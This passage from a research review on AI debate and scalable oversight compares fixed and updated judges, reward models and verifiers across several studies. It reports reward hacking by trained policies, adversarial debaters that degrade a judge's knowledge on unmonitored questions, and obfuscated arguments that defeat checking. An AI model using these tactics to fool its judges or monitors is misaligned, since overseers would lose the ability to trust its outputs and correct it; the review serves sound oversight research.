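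The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let *a* be its accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

$$
\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a
$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. With a Gemma model in the same loop, the exploitation appeared in only three of five runs.

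### Why votes helped and verdicts did not

CoVerRL and Zhou's self-play differ mainly in what they reward the generator for. CoVerRL rewards it for reaching the answer that its other solutions reached, so more persuasive wording doesn't directly increase its reward. The verifier only decides which problems to keep. Zhou's self-play rewards approval, so a wrong answer that looks right gets as much reward as a correct one.

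Zhou's remedy supports this explanation. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the candidate answer remained in view. For the training reward, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate answer. In three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Like a majority vote, this reward compares each candidate answer with others that the candidate's wording could not have influenced.

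Both methods need a model whose independent answers are usually right. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems when it was free to reason, while the policy it judged could not reason at length. In scalable oversight, by contrast, the judge is usually weaker than the policy. On programming problems, committing to a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge easier to fool, because most of the smaller judge's own programs were wrong. Both methods also need answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most open-ended research.

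The two studies differ in other ways that could affect their results. CoVerRL trained its verifier and let both roles reason, and most of its pseudo-labels were correct from the start. A cleaner comparison would keep CoVerRL's models and problems but reward the generator for the verifier's approval instead of for agreement with the vote.

### When the adversary writes the training material

Even a correct label covers only the question it answers. The accompanying transcript may contain many other claims, and in adversarial training a debater with its own goals writes that transcript. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, studied whether such a debater could damage a judge's knowledge without causing errors on the questions developers monitor.

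The researchers paired questions that shared a context, such as two questions about the same short story. Each debate was about only one of the two, the monitored question. In the adversarial version, one debater defended the correct answer to the monitored question while trying to steer the judge towards a wrong answer to the other, hidden question. They then fine-tuned judges on honest or adversarial transcripts, always with the correct label for the monitored question, and tested them without the transcripts.

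Ordinary accuracy was a poor warning sign on the story questions. A 20-billion-parameter judge trained on adversarial transcripts improved from 54% to 81% on the monitored questions and from 63% to 64% on the hidden ones. For all three judge models, adversarial transcripts led to higher accuracy on the hidden questions than honest transcripts did.

The researchers found more damage when they reworded each hidden question in up to 100 ways. They looked for a version on which the judge's confidence in the correct answer had fallen sharply compared with its gain on the monitored question. They found one for 103 of the 222 hidden story questions after adversarial training and for 90 after honest training. On 101 pairs of expert science questions, the counts were 40 and 35. The effect went in the same direction for the other two judge models.

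The differences are modest, and most of the problem comes from the honest transcripts, since fine-tuning on them also made the judge less reliable on many hidden questions. The training sets also differed in size, with 184 adversarial and 222 honest transcripts for the stories, so their content may not explain the whole difference. The adversary also knew the hidden questions in advance, which a real debater might not.

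The training method may have made the judges more vulnerable, because it taught them to reproduce the debate text, including the adversary's wording, as well as to choose the correct answer. A judge trained only on its verdicts might absorb less of that wording, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their audit has the same sampling limits as human labels. If 100 random rewordings of a question reveal no damage, an auditor can be 95% confident only that at least 97% of such rewordings are safe. Raising that share to 99% takes 299 rewordings with no damage.

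The table compares the sources of labels. With any of them, the judge can still learn things from the debaters' text that the labels don't cover.

| Source of labels | What each label records | Main cost | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth on some questions | Whether the answer is correct | An answer key, an experiment or an expert's time | Errors that appear only on unlabelled questions, and mistakes in the key |
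| Fresh human labels | What a person approved | People's time in every round | Exploits too rare to sample, and those that fool most people |
| The judge's own verdicts, including debate wins | What the judge already believed | Very little | All of its systematic errors |
| Another AI judge | What that judge approved | Computing time | Errors that both judges share |
| Majority vote over separate solutions | Which answer is most common | Many solutions to each problem | Popular wrong answers that also convince the verifier |

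## Experiments that compare a fixed and an updated judge directly

The most direct test of whether updating the judge helps is to run the same training twice, once with the judge frozen and once with it updated. Debate researchers have rarely run this comparison. Radhakrishnan reported that training the judge in parallel stopped the debaters from exploiting it, but gave no figures. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a single policy trains against a reward model or verifier. Because that policy faces no opponent, the evidence applies to debate only by analogy.

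### A reward model updated at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, read the question, the correct answer and the policy's solution. It mainly had to recognise whether the solution reached the correct answer, which is much easier than judging a debate.

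A rule-based program called Math-Verify can make the same comparison, but it often rejects correct answers written in an unusual format. On a set of labelled solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct (96%), but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions. Hong and colleagues therefore used the reward model to score the policy, and used Math-Verify only to label examples for updating the reward model.

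1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each question, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores.
2. The program picks at random one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
3. A helper model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't confirm that the new answer is wrong, the helper tries again. The result is the negative example.
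4. The reward model learns to score the positive example above the negative one, by essentially the same ranking loss as Kirchner and colleagues' verifier. If a question yields no valid pair, the program skips it.

In the comparison run, the reward model stayed fixed and only the policy learned. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
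|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Updated reward model | 58.05% | 34.88% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed from around step 120. Hong and colleagues report that it fell from 58% to below 52% while the training reward rose to nearly 1. They also list a much lower accuracy of 29.70% in their results, so the two figures may come from different checkpoints. By either figure, the Qwen policy ended up worse than before training, as did the Llama policy. When the reward model was updated, the Qwen policy's training reward stayed around 0.5 and its accuracy improved steadily.

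The updates hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard test, which stayed within half a point of 89.7%. They presumably changed its scores on unusual solutions that such a test doesn't contain, but that the policy would otherwise have learned to write.

This may have worked because each negative example is a rewritten copy of the positive one, so the two probably share most of their wording and style. A mannerism that appears in both can't help the reward model rank them, which leaves the answer as the main difference to learn from. ScamCourt's style matching served the same purpose. However, if a policy stopped giving recognisable answers to a question, Math-Verify would accept none of its solutions, and the reward model would get no update on that question. Updating the reward model at every step may have prevented this.

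With the Qwen policy, the updated reward model beat the rule-based baseline, Math-Verify, by only two or three problems out of 500. When Hong and colleagues rounded the reward model's scores to 0 or 1, as Math-Verify's are, accuracy was 57.15%, slightly below the baseline. Updating the judge clearly stopped it from failing, but there is little evidence that it became better than Math-Verify, which labelled its examples.

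### Verifiers that fall behind the generator

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of freezing a verifier when no answer key is available, in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. As in CoVerRL, one model both solves problems and verifies solutions, and its most common answers serve as labels. The method treats each problem differently depending on how many of the model's 64 attempts agree.

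| Attempts that give the most common answer | Label | Role of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | The most common answer | Trains on the label |
| 40% to 60% | The most common answer | None |
| Below 40% | The most common answer among those the verifier approves | Selects the label and trains on it |

If the verifier approves none of the candidates in the bottom row, the program skips the problem. The verifier therefore gets its most reliable training on problems where the vote is usually right, but the system relies on it for problems where the vote is often wrong. All the labels come from votes and the verifier's own approvals, never from ground truth.

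The trained model did worse on all five benchmarks when the verifier was frozen. The largest reported drop was on AIME 2025, an American competition with 30 problems.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Verifier updated | 18.2% | 47.0% |
| Verifier frozen | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| No verifier and no bonus for variety | 8.5% | 24.6% |

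The bonus rewards correct solutions of unusual length, to keep the model from settling on one way of solving a problem. Training with the frozen verifier worked little better than training with neither feature. The frozen verifier's error rate, which counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, rose above 0.35 during training, while the updated verifier's became negligible. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to a growing mismatch between the generator, which keeps improving, and the frozen verifier, which does not.

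Some of the difference may arise because the generator and verifier share weights, so training the verifier also changes the generator. Practice at checking solutions might make the model better at solving problems even if the labels stayed the same. Freezing the verifier removes that practice as well as the better labels.

*RL Tango* (2025) gives the generator and verifier separate weights and uses an answer key throughout. The verifier writes a verdict on each step of a solution. If there are *K* steps, an approved step earns the generator 1/*K* and a rejected one −1/*K*. The training signal combines these step rewards with a reward for the right final answer:

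$$
A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}
$$

Each *A* measures how a solution's reward compares with those of other attempts at the same problem. In the main experiments, α usually started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001, partly to limit reward hacking late in training. The verifier was updated once for every three generator updates and was rewarded mainly for a correct overall verdict. Because the generator's early solutions were mostly wrong, the verifier at first learned to reject everything. To correct this, classes were weighted in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so the rarer class counted more. If 10% of solutions are correct, each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one.

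With this verifier, a 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when trained on final answers alone. That comparison measures the effect of adding a verifier, not of updating it. The test with a frozen verifier used 1.5-billion-parameter models on a toy task in which they joined the last letters of a list of words. The generator trained with the frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps, improved once α had shrunk, and still finished below a generator trained without a verifier. Updating both models gave the best result.

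The frozen verifier in this test did harm because its step verdicts were inaccurate from the start, so the result is weak evidence about exploitation. A well-trained frozen verifier might have helped. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They showed a model the reference solution while it criticised an attempt, then trained a verifier to give similar feedback without seeing the reference. They froze this verifier and trained the generator to revise its attempts in response to the feedback, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

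Wu and Raghunathan started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Training it with a frozen verifier raised its first-attempt accuracy on hard problems, without the verifier's help, from 36.7% to 47.7%, while more RLVR produced no gain. Much of this gain probably came from practice at revising, since a generator that learned from its own feedback did almost as well on first attempts. They did not try updating the verifier, so the experiment can't show whether that would have been better. It does show that a frozen verifier can be safe when its verdict doesn't set the reward. A generator that persuaded this verifier to accept a wrong answer would end the exchange and get no reward.

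### Fresh preference labels in several rounds

Developers who use human feedback are more likely to replace the judge periodically than to update it at every step. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this replacement with small models. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. A new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learned from these choices and then stayed frozen while a policy with 410 million parameters trained against it.

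The first round is ordinary training against a fixed judge. In that round, the policy's gold score collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers also became harder to fool over successive rounds.

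Extra rounds also add labels, which make a reward model harder to exploit even if the answers come from the original policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. Using the comparisons from every round worked best. A sample from all the rounds, equal in size to a single round, did slightly better than the latest round alone. But even a reward model trained only on the latest round was much harder to exploit than the first one. Both had the same number of comparisons and the same initial weights, and the policy restarted from the same point, so the advantage must have come from labelling answers from a policy that had already been optimised.

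Restarting the policy also mattered. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, training never recovered from overoptimisation in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy's answers had lost much of their variety, so a better judge had less to select from. When Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of replacing the judge, they assumed that one policy would continue through all the stages. These results suggest that a developer who replaces the judge too late may also have to discard the policy.

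The simulation is favourable to updating in one respect, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas human labellers can be fooled.

### A retrained judge that was still exploited

The main contrary evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a mental-health counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They estimated the true quality of its replies with MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6.

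Training on the reward model alone raised the MindEval score to 3.69, but the score had fallen to 3.37 by step 200 while the reward kept rising. The policy's replies had become formulaic, with about 60% beginning with "Okay", up from almost none. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Their method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model fixed and adds a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. If it finds an undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, it can add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the program removes penalties that no response triggers any more. The reward at step *t* is

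$$
r_t(x,y) = R(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y)
$$

where *R* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and *n*_t is the number of current penalties that the response triggers. As in generator–critic debate, the reward changes although the underlying judge does not. Unlike a debate critic, the model that proposes penalties earns nothing for finding faults and so has no incentive to invent them.

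| | Peak score, reward model alone | Final score, reward model alone | Peak score, Dynalize | Final score, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that proposed the penalties also served as the benchmark judge, which could have biased the scores. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models, but no people, rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, both models' ratings showed a gap at least as large as the benchmark judge's.

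They then used the discovered behaviours to retrain the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs from the earlier training responses. The preferred response in each pair triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. The other response answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, trained a new reward model and used it to train a new policy. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Dynalize, run with the new reward model, found mostly different behaviours.

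The retraining barely changed accuracy on the reward model's test set, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The new model may still have learned something about the exploits, since ordinary test pairs would contain few of them, and the switch to different behaviours suggests that retraining had reduced the reward for some of the old ones. But the similar accuracy suggests that the extra pairs had not made the model a better judge in general, so other weaknesses remained that the policy could exploit.

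The choice of pairs may have contributed. The original model's scores determined which responses were labelled as preferred, so a bias not covered by the list of penalties could survive. The pairs also covered only behaviours that earlier policies had shown.

Timing is another likely reason. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model once, before training the new policy, and froze it again. Dynalize could respond to a new exploit within a few steps, and Cooper updated its reward model at every step. The experiment shows that repairing a judge once may not be enough, but it doesn't show that penalties are better than retraining at the same frequency. Baldo and colleagues argue that penalties also take less compute, because they avoid retraining the reward model and restarting the policy.

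### Whether labels and computing power were matched

None of these comparisons matched both labels and computing power. In Cooper, the updated reward model started from 58,700 training examples and could gain up to 100,000 more pairs over ten passes through 10,000 questions, while the fixed model received no additional data. Some of the difference could therefore reflect the amount of data rather than its timing. A fixed reward model trained beforehand on the same number of extra pairs would have been a fairer baseline. Updating also took extra computing power to run the helper model and train the judge.

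The latest-round version in Wolf and colleagues' experiment used the same number of labels for each reward model, but reaching the fourth round took four sets of labels and four training runs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, neither version used human labels, but the updated one had extra training on shared weights. Baldo and colleagues gave the retrained reward model about 50% more data and it still failed, so a shortage of labels in the baseline can't explain their result. Dynalize required extra computation because a language model had to check every response.

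*RL Tango* reports that a generator trained with a co-trained verifier matched in 60 steps what took 200 steps without one, a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. That figure leaves out the verifier's own training, which took 40 updates beforehand and about 20 more during the generator's 60 steps. Counting all 120 updates reduces the gain to about 1.7-fold, and this still excludes the compute used to run the verifier on every solution.

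| Study | Task | Labels used for updates | When the judge changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mathematics | Rule-based answer checks and rewritten solutions | Every step | Updating prevented the collapse seen with a fixed judge |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics and science | Majority votes and the verifier's own approvals | Throughout training, except on problems with middling agreement | Freezing the verifier lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks |
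| *RL Tango* | Joining letters | Answer key | Alternating with the generator | Updating worked best, and a frozen verifier was worse than none |
| Wolf and colleagues | General instructions | Gold reward model | Once per round, for four rounds | Less overoptimisation, with diminishing gains |
| Baldo and colleagues, retraining | Counselling | Penalty checks and the original reward model's scores | Once, before policy training | Reward hacking returned in different forms |
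| Baldo and colleagues, Dynalize | Counselling and creative writing | Behaviours identified by a language model | New penalties considered every five steps | Higher quality and much less decline |

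## Whether the contest between judge and deceiver favours the truth

After Baldo and colleagues repaired their reward model, a new policy found other ways to exploit it. If this can go on indefinitely, each update to a judge only postpones the next failure. It will end if there are no ways left for a wrong answer to win. Whether that happens depends partly on the game, and there are serious arguments on both sides. A *deceiver* here is any model that gains from a wrong verdict, such as a sneaky prover, a debater defending a false answer or a critic attacking a correct solution.

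### Why a lie may be harder to defend

An opponent can defeat a lie by exposing a single flaw in it, so a lying debater has to withstand every challenge. Irving and colleagues want the judge to decide the debate on that flaw even if the liar made other, more convincing points. An honest debater has no hidden flaw to protect, so it can answer any challenge in as much detail as the judge wants. Both debaters are allowed to defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that the best strategy is never to lie if judges always vote against a debater caught lying and lies are easier to refute than truths.

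One flaw can be enough to expose a false claim. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If Alice had said 172 and given correct counts, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

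Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, this kind of debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the frozen judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when the two players chose the pixels and the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%, because the dishonest player could change its claimed digit to fit the pixels already revealed.

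The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Why a deceiver may need only one blind spot

The case for the deceiver reverses the first argument: a judge has to withstand every kind of lie, and a deceiver has to find only one that works. Let ℓ be a false answer with its supporting argument, and let *r* be a reply. The two positions are

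$$
\text{truth favoured: } \forall \ell\; \exists r:\ \text{the judge rejects } \ell \text{ after } r
$$

$$
\text{deceiver favoured: } \exists \ell\; \forall r:\ \text{the judge accepts } \ell \text{ after } r
$$

Each statement is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true for any given question, judge and set of possible replies. The dispute is about which replies an honest debater can find and which of them the judge will understand. For the contest to favour the truth, the judge must also keep accepting correct answers whatever a deceiver says about them.

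The deceiver has the advantage of moving later. A frozen judge's way of judging is already fixed, and a co-trained judge has learned only from earlier attacks. This order is harmless under Anil and colleagues' verifier-first theorem if the judge has the best available strategy, but a real judge probably doesn't have it.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a simple model of debate in which the truth can lose. The world is a list of facts, and each debater reveals *N* of them. Debaters can't lie about a fact, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly on the revealed facts but ignores why the debaters chose them. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, either debater can reveal them all, and the truth wins. If it depends on even one more, the outcome can be completely wrong, and the paper describes three ways this can happen.

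- **Unfair questions.** Suppose a claim is true only if twelve facts hold, and the honest debater has time to show ten. If each of the other two is as likely as not, the judge gives the true claim a probability of 25%. The deceiver only has to avoid mentioning them.
- **Unstable debates.** Each new fact may reverse the judge's opinion, so that the last speaker wins. This happens when the answer depends on whether the number of facts that hold is odd or even.
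- **Distracting evidence.** The deceiver reveals a fact that looks damaging until the honest debater explains it. Each explanation takes at least one turn, and the honest debater may run out of turns.

In the unfair question, the honest debater has to defend every part of a claim. The advantage of attacking therefore comes from the structure of the claim, and the honest debater doesn't always have it. Kovařík and Carey expect debaters' commitments to matter a great deal, but their model doesn't include any. If the deceiver had to say which of the twelve facts fails, the honest debater could reveal that one and win. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if changing the speaking order in a real debate greatly changes the result, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

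### Arguments too long to check

Commitments don't help if the honest debater can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in *Debate update*, when people debated physics questions before human judges. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, because the argument contains only a few errors and is too long to search.

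A debater can construct a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw will be. It chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process on the parts of that argument. After each split, the error may be in the subclaim or in the step from the subclaim to the answer.

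Bob could find Alice's mistake among 1,024 numbers with ten choices because he always knew which half was wrong. If exactly one half was wrong at each split and he had to guess which, he would find the mistake in one debate out of 1,024 on average.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a large number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater uses a reliable mathematical test to show that the number has prime factors. The deceiver picks a suitable number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater may therefore only be able to say that there is an error somewhere, and the deceiver can say the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat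 debate, because the honest debater could probably explain why an error in its own proof would be much easier to find. They found no such difference in the physics arguments.

Rejecting all long arguments would also reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the reasoning for two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 100 at random finds the error 10% of the time.

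The PSPACE result avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with limited debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify, which may be much less than they know. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version would be too long to write out. Similarly, an experienced person may be right to trust an intuition they cannot justify step by step.

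It is uncertain how often this would happen in training. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they found the tactic less clearly useful in free-form debates, because deceivers already had simpler ways to cause confusion. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proposes that judges report probabilities, so they can express low confidence when a debate becomes too confusing. This would make wrong verdicts less harmful, but a judge that gives both sides about 50% also rewards them about equally, so training on that question would do little to encourage honesty.

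### A guessing game about style

Updating the judge doesn't guarantee progress either. Suppose a deceiver writes all its lies in one of two styles and the judge penalises one of them. As in matching pennies, the judge catches the lies only when the two styles match. If the players take turns switching to their best response, the judge switches to the deceiver's style, the deceiver changes style, and the cycle repeats.

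| Who has just updated | Judge penalises | Deceiver's style | Is the lie caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (start) | Emphatic | Emphatic | Yes |
| Deceiver | Emphatic | Plain | No |
| Judge | Plain | Plain | Yes |
| Deceiver | Plain | Emphatic | No |
| Judge | Emphatic | Emphatic | Yes |

The last row is the same as the first, so the cycle never ends. The judge catches every lie just after its own update and no lies just after the deceiver's update.

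Suppose the judge can instead check the argument, which catches a lie with probability *q* in any style, and that there are *k* styles. If the deceiver uses them all equally often, penalising one style catches 1/*k* of the lies, so checking is better when *q* exceeds 1/*k*. With *q* = 0.3, penalising one style is better when there are three styles, because it catches 33% of the lies, but checking is better when there are four, because penalising one then catches only 25%. The judge can guarantee a catch rate of *q* by checking or 1/*k* by penalising a random style, and the deceiver can hold the rate to the larger of the two by choosing styles at random.

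A judge that trains only on the latest deceiver will still cycle, because penalising that deceiver's one style catches all its lies, and checking does so only if *q* is 1. If replay gives every earlier style an equal share of the training data, the judge with *q* = 0.3 will learn to check instead once it has seen four styles.

The game leaves out honest answers. If honest answers also use the *k* styles equally often, penalising a style rejects equal shares of correct and wrong answers, so the verdict doesn't help distinguish them. Checking would also reject some correct answers by mistake. The game treats *q* as fixed, although an obfuscated argument would lower it. A real judge could also combine checking with attention to style.

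### When training converges and when it cycles

Some learning methods do reach an equilibrium in games like this, but only on average. A player has *no regret* if its average result over many rounds approaches that of the best single strategy it could have used throughout. When both players in a zero-sum game have no regret, their time-averaged play converges to an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) mentions this classic result when discussing earlier work.

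The current strategies may not converge. Suppose the judge penalises the emphatic style with probability ½ + *x*, and the deceiver uses it with probability ½ + *y*. The judge catches a lie with probability ½ + 2*xy*, and the equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. If both players adjust their probabilities at the same time by a gradient step of size η, their new values *x*′ and *y*′ satisfy

$$
x' = x + 2\eta y, \qquad y' = y - 2\eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + 4\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)
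$$

Each step therefore moves the judge and deceiver further from equilibrium, until a probability reaches 0 or 1. This matters because developers usually deploy the latest judge. A guarantee about averages would apply only if they picked a judge at random from the whole training history for each verdict.

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge reliably. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of past opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was trained with a pool, but later versions succeeded without one.

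In other games, self-play does produce steady improvement. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the result of any such game between players *v* and *w* has two parts:

$$
\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w)
$$

The first part is *transitive*, meaning that *f* gives each player a rating and the higher-rated player has the advantage. The second part, *c*, is *cyclic*, so each player's gains against some opponents balance its losses against others. Suppose each of three successive checkpoints is rated 3 points higher than the one before, but style gives the second an 8-point advantage over the first, the third the same advantage over the second, and the first the same advantage over the third. The second and third checkpoints each beat the one before by 11 points. But the third loses to the first by 2, because its 6-point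 lead in rating is smaller than its 8-point disadvantage in style. A developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would see steady progress and miss this loss.

The theorem applies to symmetric games, such as two debaters arguing before a frozen judge. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs because the generator and discriminator have different roles, and a judge and a deceiver do too. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes turn-based games symmetric by having each player take both roles. The same analysis would apply to a judge and a deceiver if they were treated as one player in this way. But transitive progress only means getting better at winning, and a debater could do that by getting steadily better at misleading a frozen judge.

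Czarnecki and colleagues proved that games with enough moves contain enormous cycles of strategies. Players can use their early moves to send each other a code, then win or lose deliberately depending on the codes. In Go, this allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Debaters who exchange free text could do the same as long as either side could still win afterwards, so such cycles are also possible in debate. But these strategies would be artificial and weak.

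"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" found that in real games such as Connect Four and StarCraft II, cycles were most common among players of middling skill and rarer among the strongest, which gives the games the shape of a spinning top. The paper also simulated training against a group of past players, replacing the oldest each time with one that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest player in almost every real game. In the Disc game, an artificial game with no transitive part, no group size stopped the cycling.

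Strong self-play programs can cycle too. *JiangJun* (2023) reports non-transitive results among successive versions of an AlphaZero program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess). None of these studies included debate, so it is unknown whether debate becomes less cyclic as the players improve, or how many past deceivers a judge would need to train against.

The judge and the deceiver may also have unequal stakes. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs observed that a rabbit runs for its life while a fox runs only for its dinner, so natural selection puts more pressure on the rabbit. Training can create a similar imbalance. If one kind of lie makes up 1% of the judge's data, missing it every time lowers the judge's accuracy by only one percentage point, while a deceiver that depends on that lie loses everything when it stops working. In training, unlike in nature, a developer can choose the stakes,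 for example by giving rare lies more weight.

### Learning an unknown judge's rules

Proofs that honesty wins usually assume that the debaters know how the judge will respond to every argument. Lechner and colleagues ask what happens when they have to find out. Their judge, the verifier, follows one fixed rule from a known set of possible rules. In each round:

1. The debaters receive a question with two possible answers.
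2. The Proposer predicts the answer, and the Responder argues against it.
3. The verifier gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never learn the correct answer.

A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer's prediction was wrong. Under each possible rule, exactly one answer to each question has a winning strategy, and that answer is defined as correct. The theory therefore assumes that the truth wins under perfect play, and is about whether the debaters can learn to play well enough for the truth to win in practice.

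The main positive result concerns debaters that cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. An adversary chooses the questions and verdicts, which must always be consistent with at least one possible rule. Lechner and colleagues define the *debate learning dimension* as the number of mistakes this adversary can force. For debaters that don't choose at random, this number is exactly the smallest upper limit on mistakes that they can guarantee.

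For debaters that compete, the total number of mistakes over *T* rounds is limited by their regret:

$$
\text{mistakes}(T) \le R_{\text{Proposer}}(T) + R_{\text{Responder}}(T)
$$

The Proposer's regret is the number of debates it loses. The Responder's regret is the number it loses, excluding those in which the Proposer had the correct answer and arguments that no reply could defeat. The Responder's job is thus to refute any argument that can be refuted. Whenever the prediction is wrong, one player's regret increases.

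A Responder that minimises its worst-case losses can still allow many mistakes. In one example, the debaters face the same question in each of *T* debates. The Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments, and keeps any combination that wins. The first argument makes the verifier give the correct answer, while the second lets the Responder choose the verdict. A perfect Proposer would win every debate, so every Responder has the same worst-case losses, including one that always concedes. Against that Responder, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument wins every debate with the wrong answer. The Proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least *T*/4. Against a Responder that refutes whenever it can, the expected number is at most 1.5.

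In a second example, even debaters that minimise worst-case regret can be wrong on half the rounds, while cooperative debaters make at most one mistake. The verifier always gives the correct answer to one special question, whatever the debaters say. On every other question, the Proposer has to guess which argument will win, so it can't guarantee losing fewer than half the debates. It can therefore minimise worst-case regret even if it guesses at random each time the special question comes up.

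Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative training deserves more attention. But a Proposer that remembered the last verdict would also make at most one mistake on the special question, and a Responder trained by reinforcement learning would earn more by refuting than by conceding. The examples show weaknesses in worst-case standards more than a general disadvantage of competition. The cooperative debaters are also assumed to be aiming for the correct answer, and debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

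The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying for debate. If the verifier gives at most *k* wrong verdicts and the debate learning dimension is *d*, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, a few wrong labels add only about one mistake each, plus smaller terms.

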